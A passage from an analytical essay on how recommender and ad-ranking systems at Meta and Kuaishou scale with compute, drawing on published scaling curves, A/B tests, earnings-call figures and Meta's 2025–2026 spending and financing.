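Meta has also developed a system, the Adaptive Ranking Model, that runs much larger models while the user waits. It launched on Instagram in late 2025. Meta describes adding hardware alone as "economically unsustainable", so its engineers focused on removing repeated work.

Older models processed the user's history separately for every candidate ad. Suppose processing a history takes 100 units of compute, scoring one ad takes 1 unit, and there are 500 candidates. The old method takes 50,500 units. The Adaptive Ranking Model processes the history once and reuses the result for every ad, which takes 600 units. The saved compute can go toward a more complex model or a longer history.

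The system also sends different requests to models of different sizes, depending on the user's context and apparent intent. It stores some numbers at lower precision and spreads the lookup tables over several processors. Meta reports response times on the order of 100 milliseconds for a model with about a trillion parameters. Meta has not published a scaling curve for this system, so the results show that a larger model can be fast enough but not how much each additional unit of serving compute helps.

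### The same pattern at Kuaishou

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, provides a comparison from outside Meta. OneRec replaces the usual series of models, which first find candidates and then rank them, with a single model. It gives each video a three-part code, and the model generates the code of the video to recommend, much as a language model generates words.

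Kuaishou's engineers trained versions of their recommender with 15 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and the larger ones made better predictions. The engineers also raised hardware utilisation during training from 4.6% to 23.7%, close to Meta's figure for GEM. The report puts typical utilisation for large language models at about 40%, so recommenders at both companies were harder to run efficiently.

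OneRec improved quickly over the first 10 billion training examples and much more slowly after that, though it was still improving beyond 100 billion. Kuaishou's system processes about 18 billion examples a day, so the rapid improvement needed only about 13 hours of data, far less than the company already had. This fits the low values of δ from the search and news experiments.

The next version needed far less compute. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the original design used almost 98% of its FLOPs to process the user's history and other context, and only 2% to generate the recommendation. The new design simplified the context processing. At about a billion parameters, it reached a loss of 3.27 with 19 billion FLOPs, while the best version of the older design needed 204 billion to reach 3.26. This engineering improvement, which came from outside the money loop, had about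 the same effect as an elevenfold increase in compute.

Kuaishou's results make it less likely that scaling in recommenders is specific to Meta's data. But Kuaishou, like Meta, has an interest in presenting its systems as successful. Both companies trained on private logs, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments or check whether less favorable results went unpublished.

### One doubling and ten doublings

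The curve from Ardalani and colleagues can be used to calculate how much more compute would reduce error. Their best model has an error of 1, and the floor is 0.98, which leaves 0.02 that compute can reduce. With the curve's exponent, β, at 0.15, doubling compute multiplies the reducible part by 2^(−0.15), or 0.90. That part falls from 0.020 to 0.018, and the total error from 1 to 0.998, an improvement of 0.2%.

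Ten doublings multiply compute by 1,024. The reducible part of the error is then multiplied by 2^(−1.5), or 0.35, and falls to 0.007. The total error is 0.987, an improvement of 1.3%, which is between six and seven times the gain from the first doubling. With β at 0.12, the improvement is 0.16% after one doubling and 1.1% after ten.

The table compares this with the other published results. Elasticity here means the percentage fall in error when compute rises by 1%.

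| Source of the curve | One doubling | Ten doublings | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardalani and colleagues, lookup-table model | 0.2% | 1.1–1.3% | 0.002–0.003 |
| Zhai and colleagues, sequence model for ranking | 0.7% | 7% | 0.01 |
| Xiong and colleagues, background model | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.0004 |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters | 1.8% | Not calculated | 0.03 |

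The OneRec figure is not directly comparable with the others because it measures errors in predicting the parts of a video's code. The first three rows all use normalised entropy, yet Zhai and colleagues' curve is about 25 times as steep as Xiong and colleagues'. Zhai and colleagues enlarged a whole recommender over a thousandfold range of compute, while Xiong and colleagues enlarged one part of an ad system that was already strong and kept the rest fixed. In that system, doubling the background model's compute would improve the final ranking model by about 0.015%, less than the 0.02% they consider statistically significant.

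Estimating the loop gain also requires converting prediction error into a measure of user behaviour. Zhai and colleagues' rule of thumb is that reducing normalised entropy by 0.001 generally raises the main engagement measures by 0.5%. On their curve, doubling compute would then raise engagement by about 1.8%, and κ, measured in engagement, would be about 0.027.

This rule fits their own live test only roughly. It predicts a gain of about 7% in the main engagement measure, but they observed 12.4%. It also predicts a gain of about 10% in consumption, but they observed 4.4%. Allowing for errors of that size, κ would be between 0.01 and 0.05. The rule fits the ad system even less well. Under the rule, the 0.25% fall in error that Xiong and colleagues report would raise outcomes by at most 1.25%, but they measured a 4.3% rise in conversions.

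Some of the improvement attributed to compute in scaling curves can also come from data. Ardalani and colleagues increased compute partly by adding examples, and Zhai and colleagues partly by using longer histories. The formula for g has separate terms for data and compute, so adding δ from one study to κ from another may count some of the same improvement twice. Longer histories are a mixed case, because the platform had often already logged the events but lacked the compute to use them. Extra compute then makes old data useful without any increase in user activity.

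### What compute can't overcome

Part of the constant γ comes from events that a platform never logs and no model could foresee, but γ also reflects the limits of a particular design and its inputs. Zhai and colleagues reduced error by about 2.5% on one task and 2.7% on another compared with the older production model, whereas on the curve for lookup tables, error could fall only 2% further. The studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a new architecture can reduce error below the floor estimated for an old one.

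Training a recommender is a continuing expense because data goes stale, which is why Zhai and colleagues measure training compute per day. A platform that cut this spending would gradually lose some of its model's accuracy.

Age also reduces the value of the most informative events. Xiong and colleagues gave models histories of 1,000 events with different mixtures of ad views and conversions, and an equal mixture worked best. Conversions are better evidence of what a person wants to buy, but they are rare, so a history of only conversions reached too far into the past and increased error by about 0.1%.

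A platform can't avoid the need for new data by training repeatedly on the same log, because the model would begin to overfit, memorising details of its examples that don't help with new ones. Even with a single pass through the data, Ardalani and colleagues found that error on the training examples fell faster than error on new examples as the dataset grew, with exponents of 0.20 and 0.12. Large lookup tables make memorisation easier. Meta notes that oversized tables overfit, while in undersized ones unrelated items share a row. Platforms also can't keep personal data indefinitely, which limits how far back the log can go.

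Serving costs are another limit, because each improvement must be worth its cost across an enormous number of requests. Kuaishou's recommender handles more than 400,000 requests a second and must respond within half a second, according to the *OneRec Technical Report*. When the engineers had OneRec generate more candidate videos per request, its recommendations scored better on the company's predicted measures. They stopped at 512 candidates because they judged the further gain from 1,024 too small for the extra compute.

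### Learning from the platform's own choices

A platform records how people respond to the posts it shows them, but not how they would have responded to the rest. If an old model never showed someone woodworking videos, the log contains no evidence that this person would enjoy them. A larger model can fit the log more closely and still fail to show them those videos. Its measured error may fall anyway, because engineers usually test it on posts the old model selected.

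Kuaishou's engineers thought OneRec could not outperform their old system if it only learned to predict which videos that system would show. They therefore had OneRec generate its own recommendations for a sample of users, and used a second model to score each recommendation by how much the user would probably like it.

The second model can also make mistakes, which OneRec could learn to exploit. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* describes using real users' responses to reduce this risk. Live results improved further when the training data included responses to OneRec's own recommendations. This is some evidence for part of the data loop, since deploying the model produced data that was especially useful for improving it. But the benefit came from the source of the data, and the engineers did not test whether a larger audience would have produced a better model.

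Training a recommender on choices it has influenced can also make it serve users less well, even as it collects more data. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated people choosing items with the help of recommenders that learned from those choices. Repeated training made people's behaviour more alike than their tastes justified. People also benefited less than they would have from better-matched items, and some lost more than others. The simulated users followed simple rules, so the effect may differ in size on a real platform.

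Platforms can reduce the problem through exploration, which means showing users some posts of uncertain appeal to see how they respond. As in the bandit simulations, some users get worse recommendations at first. The benefit is also hard to measure in an ordinary A/B test, because if exploration in one group reveals that a new video is good, the shared model soon recommends it to the other group too, and the difference between the groups disappears.

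In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, a study on a short-video platform with billions of users, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided the videos as well as the users, so that what the system learned in one group could not help the other. Exploration increased the number of new videos that found an audience. In a separate experiment, they withheld part of the video collection from some users, and those users had a worse experience. Together, these results suggest that exploration benefits users in the long run by increasing the number of videos the system can recommend with confidence.

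Su and colleagues inferred the long-term benefit by linking these two experiments, not by observing a full cycle of the data loop. But like the bandit simulations, their result suggests that a platform could improve its data by changing what it shows, even if users spent no more time on the service.

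## Live tests: from better ranking to more attention and revenue

A more accurate ranking model strengthens the feedback loops only if people and advertisers respond to it. In the loop-gain formula, the elasticity λ describes the response of user activity, and μ describes the response of revenue per unit of activity. Platforms estimate such effects with A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a new ranking model and the rest keep the old one. They publish few of the results, and when they do, they often leave out how long the test ran or what the control group saw.

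### Meta's quarterly figures

Meta regularly tells investors how much its ranking improvements have achieved. The table below lists the main figures from its *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) and *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), and from the July 2026 call on the second quarter.

"Test" marks figures that Meta described as coming from a test or pilot. "Year on year" marks changes from the same quarter a year earlier, whatever the cause. "Attribution" marks rises that Meta credited to its ranking or ad models without explaining how it separated their effect from other causes.

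| Quarter | What rose | Change | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Time spent on Facebook | 5% | Attribution |
| Q3 2025 | Time spent on Threads | 10% | Attribution |
| Q3 2025 | Video time on Instagram | Over 30% | Year on year |
| Q3 2025 | Conversions on Instagram, new ad-ranking model | Over 2% | Test |
| Q3 2025 | Conversions from app ads | Nearly 3% | Attribution |
| Q4 2025 | Views of unpaid posts on Facebook | 7% | Attribution |
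| Q4 2025 | Time spent on Threads | 20% | Attribution |
| Q4 2025 | Viewing time for Instagram Reels, US | Over 30% | Year on year |
| Q4 2025 | Ad clicks on Facebook | 3.5% | Attribution |
| Q4 2025 | Conversion rate on Instagram, new ad-ranking model | 3% | Attribution |
| Q1 2026 | Time spent on Instagram Reels | 10% | Attribution |
| Q1 2026 | Video time on Facebook | Over 8% | Change from previous quarter |
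| Q1 2026 | Video time on Facebook, US and Canada | 9% | Attribution |
| Q1 2026 | Conversion rate for ads that aim to get people to view a web page | Over 6% | Attribution |
| Q1 2026 | Conversion rate on Facebook and Instagram, wider use of a larger ad model | 1.6% | Attribution |
| Q2 2026 | Sessions on Instagram, largest single Reels ranking release | 0.15% | Attribution |
| Q2 2026 | Time spent on Instagram | At least 10% | Year on year |
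| Q2 2026 | Video time on Facebook | 9% | Year on year |
| Q2 2026 | Ad clicks on Facebook | 8.3% | Attribution |
| Q2 2026 | Conversions on Facebook | 15.7% | Attribution |
| Q2 2026 | App-event conversions on Instagram | 1% | Test |

Meta tied only two of the 21 figures to a test, and both are small. Many of the attributions probably also rest on A/B tests, but a quarterly figure could be the sum of several tests that ran in different weeks against different versions of the product. The table may also count one gain twice, because the ad-ranking model that Meta piloted on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, with a gain of over 2%, could be the one it launched there in the fourth, with a gain of 3%.

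The table has no row for the third quarter of 2026. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* attributes the 8.3% rise in clicks and the 15.7% rise in conversions to that quarter, but they are second-quarter results. Both figures, as well as the article's 1% pilot result and quotation from Mark Zuckerberg, match Meta's call of 29 July almost word for word. In its October results, Meta (2026) credited AI with "substantial incremental advertising revenue" but did not give an amount.

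Meta's largest single improvement to Reels ranking raised Instagram sessions, or visits to the app, by only 0.15%, much less than the other figures. People can stay longer without visiting more often, and Meta said the release had done particularly well on time spent and reshares, but it gave no numbers.

If the two large advertising figures for the second quarter of 2026 compare the same groups of users, together they imply that conversions per click rose by about 7%. In that case, the new models were selecting ads that people acted on as well as ads they clicked.

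Zuckerberg said in April 2026 that Meta was seeing "an increasing return" on its ability to improve engagement and value for advertisers. But larger gains each quarter could simply reflect larger spending. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Meta doubled the number of GPUs that train GEM, its main ad model, and ad clicks on Facebook rose by 3.5%. If the extra GPUs had caused the whole rise, the elasticity of clicks with respect to GEM's training compute would be about 0.05. The true value is probably lower, because Meta also introduced a new architecture for processing user histories at the same time and credited both changes with the gain.

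An analyst asked on the January 2026 call how more compute translates into ad revenue. Susan Li, the finance chief, said she did not have "an extremely precise answer", but she expected further gains from giving the larger models more compute.

### Impressions, prices and users

Meta defines its totals the same way each quarter, so they are easier to interpret than its lifts. All changes below are year on year.

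| Quarter | Ad impressions | Average price per ad | Ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +14% | +10% | +26% |
| Q4 2025 | +18% | +6% | +24% |
| Q1 2026 | +19% | +12% | +33% |
| Q2 2026 | +14% | +12% | +27% |
| Q3 2026 | +10% | +14% | +26% (total revenue) |

New users account for part of the growth in impressions. Meta (2025) reported 8% more daily users in September 2025 than a year earlier. By September 2026 that growth had slowed to 3%. Impressions per daily user, calculated from the growth in impressions and in users, rose by about 5.6% in the September 2025 quarter and 6.8% in the September 2026 quarter. Growth in total impressions therefore slowed because Meta added fewer new users.

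Time per user could have grown more slowly than impressions per user, because over the same period Meta brought ads to Threads and to WhatsApp's Status feature in more countries, and adjusted how many ads people saw elsewhere.

Exchange rates helped raise prices in the first half of 2026 and accounted for four of the 33 percentage points of revenue growth in the first quarter. By the third quarter, they made no difference to growth. Slower growth in impressions may have supported prices instead, since Meta had previously said that extra impressions in cheaper regions were lowering the average price.

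### Switching the ranking off

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known independent evidence. Around the 2020 US election, the researchers worked with Meta to study about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months, randomly chosen participants saw the newest posts first instead of a ranked feed. The researchers were mainly looking for effects on political attitudes and found no measurable change, but they also recorded how long people spent on the platforms.

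Participants were unusually active. On Facebook, those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Switching to the chronological feed therefore reduced time on Facebook by about 21%. On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84%, which implies a fall of about 11%.

Compared with a chronological feed, Facebook's entire ranking system increased the time these people spent by about 26%. Zuckerberg's claim of 5% more time in a single quarter is about a fifth of that. Both figures could be right, because feeds now depend more on ranking. In 2020 the feed consisted largely of posts from friends and accounts users chose to follow, so even an unranked version was fairly relevant. Today's feeds include many videos from strangers, and a chronological list of every public video would be almost useless.

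The experiment may also understate the effect of ranking in 2020. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds and kept posting, liking and commenting. If Facebook had switched everyone to a chronological feed, some of those friends would have posted less, leaving everyone else with less to read.

A later experiment on X suggests that a feed algorithm also has a lasting effect on which accounts people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and led them to follow new accounts, which they kept following after the algorithm was turned off. A chronological feed can therefore still benefit from the algorithm's earlier recommendations, so turning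 the algorithm off won't reveal its full contribution.

Neither experiment shows how much attention a platform gains by replacing a good recommender with a better one, which is what matters for λ. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Using viewing data from Netflix, it estimates that replacing the platform's recommender with a simple popularity-based list would reduce engagement by 12%, while replacing it with matrix factorisation, a technique that was among the best available in the late 2000s, would reduce engagement by only 4%.

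By that estimate, more than a decade of progress in recommendation increased viewing by about 4%. Recommendations may matter less on Netflix than on TikTok, because Netflix has a much smaller catalogue and its users often arrive knowing what they want to watch. The estimate also depends on a model of viewers' choices, although the researchers used random variation in the recommendations to check it.

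### More ads and better ads

A platform can also earn more without improving its models by raising its ad load, the number of ads shown for a given amount of use. Users may respond to a higher ad load by leaving, as they might to a higher price.

Pandora, an American music-streaming service, randomly divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups and gave each group a different ad load for 21 months (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, 2018). Each additional ad per hour eventually reduced listening by about 2%. Some people stopped using Pandora, while others paid for the version without ads.

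The loss appeared slowly, and a one-month experiment would have found only a third of it. If a service goes from four ads an hour to five, after a month listening is down by 0.7% and the service delivers 24% more ads. In the long run, listening falls by 2% and the increase in ads is 22.5%. The extra ads therefore permanently reduce the activity that feeds the data loop.

Google studied a different response in *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). The company showed groups of searchers different ads for a period and then gave all of them the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what they had learned during the first period. People who had seen irrelevant ads, or had clicked through to poor websites, became less likely to click on later ads, an effect the researchers call "ads blindness". Google used the findings to justify halving the ad load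 on its mobile search pages, which it expected to benefit the business in the long run.

Better ad selection therefore has a second benefit. A relevant ad may earn money today and also make the user more willing to look at ads later, so a short test could underestimate μ.

Ads in a feed may drive away fewer people than ads that interrupt music, since users can scroll past them. For years, Facebook has shown no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) asked people in this group and ordinary users how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The median was about $32, with no significant difference between the groups, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than about 10%. But the study measured how much people valued Facebook, and someone could value it equally while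 using it less.

Platforms can also keep the number of ads constant and choose better moments to show them. A person browsing for a tent may welcome an ad that would annoy someone catching up on family news. According to Meta, in the second half of 2025, moving ads between users and sessions on Facebook affected revenue almost four times as much as increasing the ad load. Only the gain from better timing counts towards μ, because it came from better prediction.

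### Kuaishou's test results

Kuaishou's published results are easier to interpret than Meta's because Kuaishou identifies them as A/B tests. Its OneRec system increased time spent by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in a simplified version called Kuaishou Lite. The second version of OneRec brought gains of 0.47% and 0.74%.

These are small effects for a complete redesign. Kuaishou's system was already good, and its users had little more time to spend on the app. In the third quarter of 2025, the average daily user spent about 134 minutes on it, compared with 132 a year earlier.

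The commercial effects were much larger. When Kuaishou used OneRec to recommend offers from local businesses such as restaurants, orders rose by 18% and their total value by 21%. Meta's figures show a similar contrast between the 0.15% rise in Instagram sessions and the 15.7% rise in conversions on Facebook. A recommender can easily change which restaurant people choose, but people have limited time to spend on an app.

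Kuaishou's accounts fit this pattern too. Its daily users grew by about 2% over the year to the third quarter of 2025, and time per user by a little over 1%, while online marketing revenue grew by 14%. Marketing revenue per minute of use therefore rose by about 10%. Better ad models could explain some of this rise, but so could stronger demand from the merchants who sell through the app.

### Why test gains shrink

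Viewing time can't grow 10% every quarter indefinitely. If Kuaishou's average of 134 minutes a day per user grew at that rate, it would reach seven hours after three years.

The same improvement in quality also adds less time on a platform as the platform takes up more of a person's day. Suppose someone has five free hours and spends one of them on a video app, so the odds of choosing the app are 1 to 4. A standard model of choice assumes that better quality raises those odds. Raising them by 1% increases time on the app by about 0.8%. If the person already spends four of the five hours there, the same improvement increases it by only about 0.2%. By this reasoning, λ falls as a platform's share of people's time rises.

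Some of the extra time users spend on a platform comes from its competitors. When Guess and colleagues tracked some participants' phone use, they found signs that people with a chronological Facebook feed spent more time on Instagram, and that those with a chronological Instagram feed spent more on TikTok and YouTube. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg relied on similar evidence of switching when he rejected the US government's claim that Meta held a monopoly. If TikTok improves its ranking as quickly as Instagram does, both companies can report successful tests while neither gains time from the other.

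Extra time on one product can also come from the same company's other products. An increase in time on Reels may come partly from Instagram's ordinary feed, and people who leave Facebook for Instagram add nothing to Meta's total. A test that counts only the improved part of an app will overstate the gain.

Novelty can also make gains short-lived. People may explore an unfamiliar selection of videos for a week and then return to their usual habits. In the Pandora experiment, by contrast, a small early response grew as people adjusted. A two-week test can therefore overstate or understate the lasting effect.

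Adding up the results of successful tests introduces a further error, known as the winner's curse. Suppose engineers test 1,000 changes that have no effect, and each result has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. About 25 will look like statistically significant improvements, with an average measured gain of 0.23%. If the company launches all 25 and adds up the results, it will report a total gain of almost 6% when the true gain is zero. Lee and Shen (2018) describe this problem in *Winner's Curse*, based on work at Airbnb, and propose a correction.

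Real improvements can also overlap. If two teams each find a way to show newer videos, and each change gains 2% when tested alone, the second will add less once the first is in place. Some gains only prevent a decline. The old model in a test gets worse as its data on users goes out of date, so the new model can produce 2% more viewing than the old one while total viewing stays flat over time.

Companies can avoid many of these errors with a holdout, a small group of users who keep the old system for six months or a year while everyone else receives every update. The difference between the groups measures the combined effect of all the changes. Meta's prepared remarks on these calls give the gains from individual changes and overall growth, but no holdout result showing how much of the growth came from those changes.

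Meta's figures for Facebook video suggest that the gap could be large. Meta reported that total video time rose by more than 8% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Three months later, it reported that video time was 9% higher than a year earlier. The other three quarterly changes in that year must have added up to about 1% or less, even though Meta had reported improvements to Facebook's ranking in several of those quarters. Some of the 8% may have been seasonal, for instance if people watch more video in winter. Ranking would then have contributed less to growth in that quarter and more in the others, but the total for the year would still be 9%.

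### Estimating λ and μ

Estimating λ requires measures of quality and activity from the same test. The live test of Meta's sequence model by Zhai and colleagues provides both if we treat its main engagement measure (up 12.4%) as a proxy for quality and its consumption measure (up 4.4%) as a proxy for activity. That would make λ about 0.35.

The search study by Allcott and colleagues implies a similar λ of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which comes from dividing their δλ of about 0.01 for Bing by a δ of 0.025 to 0.036. The match may be a coincidence, because a search engine gains activity mainly when people switch to it, while a feed can also keep its existing users for longer.

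For a large platform, a λ of 0.4 is probably near the upper end because novelty fades and users have limited attention. A range of about 0.1 to 0.4 seems reasonable, though the lower figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. λ should be lower still for the industry as a whole.

The value of μ depends on how advertisers respond. Suppose quality is measured in conversions, and better ad selection produces 10% more of them from the same impressions. If competition leads advertisers to pay as much per conversion as before, revenue per impression also rises by 10%, and μ is 1. If every advertiser has a fixed budget, they get more conversions for the same money, and μ is 0.

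Ordinary A/B tests can mismeasure revenue gains because both groups of users draw on the same advertisers' budgets. Suppose an advertiser spends $100 a day, normally $50 on each half of the users. If a better model finds more buyers in the test half, the advertiser might spend $60 there and only $40 on the control half. The test would show a 50% increase in revenue, but the platform would still earn $100. *Trustworthy and Powerful Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2021) describes how LinkedIn avoids this by dividing each advertiser's budget between the two groups before the test begins.

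Even a budget-split test mainly measures the immediate response. An advertiser who gets more customers per dollar may increase its budget next quarter, which would raise μ over time. Meta's average price per ad can't be used to work out how much of the 15.7% gain in conversions advertisers paid for, because too many other things affect that price. Meta's figures are compatible with any value of μ between 0 and 1.

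This μ applies to improvements in choosing ads. An improvement in choosing videos could have a quite different effect, and could even reduce revenue per minute. For example, if a better feed leads someone to watch ten more minutes of long videos with few ad breaks, total revenue rises but revenue per minute falls.

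## Company accounts and an estimate of the loop's strength

Outsiders can't directly observe the money loop, from revenue to ranking compute and back, because Meta and its competitors don't publish how much ranking compute they have. They do report total revenue and total spending on equipment. Meta's accounts are the most useful because advertising brought in about 98% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

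### A year of spending at Meta

Operating cash flow is the money a business takes in after paying its running costs, such as salaries and electricity. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which for Meta are mostly servers, data centres and network equipment. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex.

| Billions of dollars | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
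| Revenue | 51.2 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Operating cash flow | 30.0 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Capex | 19.4 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| Cash and securities at end of quarter | 44.4 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| Debt at end of quarter | 28.8 | 83.7 | 83.7 |

Most of these figures come from Meta's results for the third quarter of 2025 and for the second and third quarters of 2026 (Meta, 2026). The latest debt figure comes from 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the October 2026 earnings call.

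Meta's quarterly revenue rose by $13.4 billion over the year, but its operating cash flow rose by only $2.8 billion. Meta was paying more to run its data centres and to use other companies' cloud services and AI models. The settlement with the state attorneys general cut the latest quarter's profit by $9.9 billion, but it probably explains little of the fall in free cash flow, because Meta will pay it over ten years.

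Meta's capex grew much faster than its revenue, rising from 38% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 54% a year later. If the share had stayed at 38%, revenue growth would have raised quarterly capex by about $5 billion. It rose by $15.5 billion, so about two-thirds of the increase came from Meta's decision to invest a larger share of its revenue.

Some of that money used to go to shareholders. Meta spent $3.2 billion buying back its shares in the third quarter of 2025. Its release for the same quarter of 2026 lists $1.4 billion of dividends and no buybacks.

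### Borrowing against future profit

Meta's debt rose by about $55 billion in the year to September 2026. Its cash and securities rose by $38 billion over the same period, equal to more than two-thirds of the new debt. Meta went from having $15.6 billion more cash than debt to having slightly more debt than cash. Hargreaves Lansdown (2026), a British investment firm, puts Meta's net debt at $29.6 billion, including lease obligations.

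Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts on the company's July 2026 call that it was using more debt to lower its overall cost of capital. She said long-term borrowing suited AI infrastructure because those projects take years to pay off. The day before, Meta had announced a venture with the investment company BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas. In such ventures, outside investors can pay for buildings that a platform would otherwise fund itself. Depending on the terms, Meta's costs may then appear in its accounts later as rent or fees, instead of as capital spending today.

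In October 2026, Meta also announced Class C shares, which carry no voting rights. It plans to give existing shareholders one for each share they hold, once the new class takes effect in January 2027. This raises no money by itself, but Meta could later sell more of these shares without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control of the company. The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) reports that Meta could also use them to pay employees or buy other businesses. That would leave more cash for data centres. Executives said on the October call that they had no specific plan to raise money with the shares.

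All of these methods let a platform buy computers before it has earned the money to pay for them. For example, a hypothetical platform with annual revenue of $100 billion and $5 billion worth of ranking computers could borrow $5 billion and double its ranking compute without any increase in user activity.

If the elasticity of revenue with respect to ranking compute (ε) is 0.10, revenue rises by about $7.2 billion a year, and the platform can soon repay the loan. If ε is 0.01, revenue rises by only $0.7 billion a year. The machines last about five years, so the added revenue totals $3.5 billion, less than the platform borrowed. Compute doubles immediately in both cases, and the difference appears only when the platform has to repay the debt.

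A year of heavy capex is therefore much better evidence of what managers and lenders expect than of what the loop has already earned. Lenders could fund more compute on the strength of promising A/B tests, before any extra revenue arrives, which would speed up the money loop. But expectations also change for reasons unrelated to users' attention. Meta might spend more because a competitor has released an impressive chatbot, or less because interest rates have risen.

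### How Meta and investors read the same accounts

Meta attributes its results to AI. "Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said in the company's release for the third quarter of 2026. In the release, Meta credits AI with already improving its existing advertising business, but it expects the work of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group that builds its most advanced AI models, to take longer to produce returns. Meta expects strong revenue growth throughout 2027. Without the charge for the settlement, its operating income would have risen by 11% over the year.

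On the October 2025 call, an analyst asked Li for early test results that would justify the spending. Li said Meta tracks the growth of conversions weighted by their value, and that these were growing faster than impressions, but she gave no number. When asked later about the scale of future improvements, she pointed to the size of the business. At late-2026 revenue, a 1% improvement would bring in about $2.6 billion a year, so Meta can profit from small percentage gains.

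Investors mostly accept that better ranking is profitable, but they worry about Meta's other spending. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta's free cash flow had fallen by 91% in a year, and that the midpoint of its revenue forecast for the next quarter was below what analysts expected. Revenue in that quarter exceeded the top of Meta's forecast range, but free cash flow turned negative.

*Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who wrote that investors still wanted to know how the spending would lead to returns for shareholders. Analysts' average forecast for Meta's 2026 capex had risen by more than $14 billion since April, to about $140 billion. Otto expected the industry's capex on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

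Hargreaves Lansdown calls Meta's core business one of the strongest in the market, but describes a "funding gap" and sees the Class C shares as a way to fill it. Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse AI Momentum Wins Over Analysts* reports that other analysts were divided. UBS said AI was already strengthening advertising, while TD Cowen expected Meta to issue debt or shares over the coming years to pay for its infrastructure. Piper Sandler raised its forecasts for both revenue and spending.

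Most of this disagreement is about whether Meta's new AI products will ever earn enough. People on either side could believe that ranking compute is very profitable or that it has almost reached its limit. Judging the money loop requires knowing how much of the spending goes to ranking.

### How much of the compute reaches ranking

On Meta's October 2025 call, Zuckerberg said that the company was running its apps and advertising business in a "compute-starved" state. He said Meta was using a lot of its resources for future projects, although more compute would also unlock a huge amount of opportunity in the existing business. Li said capex would grow in 2026 for the superintelligence group, AI for the core business, and non-AI purposes, and that the superintelligence group's needs were "growing the most".

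These statements imply that ranking's share of Meta's AI compute was falling, or at least that Meta planned for it to fall. Ranking compute could still have grown quickly, because the total was growing so fast. Suppose ranking uses 40 of 100 units of compute one year and 54 of 180 the next. Its share falls from 40% to 30%, but its compute grows by 35%. If it uses only 36 of the 180 units, its share falls to 20% and its compute shrinks by 10%. Meta has not published figures that would distinguish between these cases.

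Demand from other uses has increased since then. In July 2026, Zuckerberg listed personal agents, business services and selling computing capacity directly as possible uses, and said that other companies had offered to buy capacity for much more than Meta had paid for it. Muse, the AI agent that Meta launched in September, takes up servers that Meta could otherwise use for ranking, and it needs so much compute that Meta has limited it to the United States and Canada. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* quotes a forecast by Bank of America analysts that Muse will use capacity but bring in no revenue until at least the end of 2027.

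Zuckerberg also described ranking as a use for leftover capacity. He said that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives later than the most optimistic forecasts suggest, Meta will use its extra computers to improve its core business. In the worst case, it would build new infrastructure more slowly until its needs caught up with its capacity. Ranking compute might therefore increase most when Meta's other AI projects fall short of expectations, even if user attention and revenue stay flat.

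Ranking is also becoming harder to separate from other AI. Meta now uses a large language model to analyse every public post in Instagram's feed and Reels, and passes the results to its ranking systems. Running that model counts as ranking compute, because it is part of the optimiser. The cost of training it is harder to classify, since Meta would have trained it for chatbots and agents anyway. According to 东方财富网's translation, Meta has begun testing whether its newest model, Muse Wonder, can improve the recommendation and ad systems by itself. If it can, some spending on general AI would strengthen the optimiser without appearing in any budget for ranking.

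On the October 2026 call, Zuckerberg said that Meta had not yet found a limit to how much compute its core business could use. A business can keep finding profitable uses for compute even if each additional unit earns less than the one before, so his statement is compatible with an ε far below 1.

### Alphabet, ByteDance and Snap

Other companies' accounts are even harder to interpret. The table compares Meta's third-quarter 2025 results with those of Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, and Snap, the much smaller company behind Snapchat.

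| Company | Revenue | Capex | Capex as a share of revenue | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $102.3 billion | $24.0 billion | 23% | $24.5 billion |
| Meta | $51.2 billion | $19.4 billion | 38% | $10.6 billion |
| Snap | $1.5 billion | $0.05 billion | 4% | $0.09 billion |

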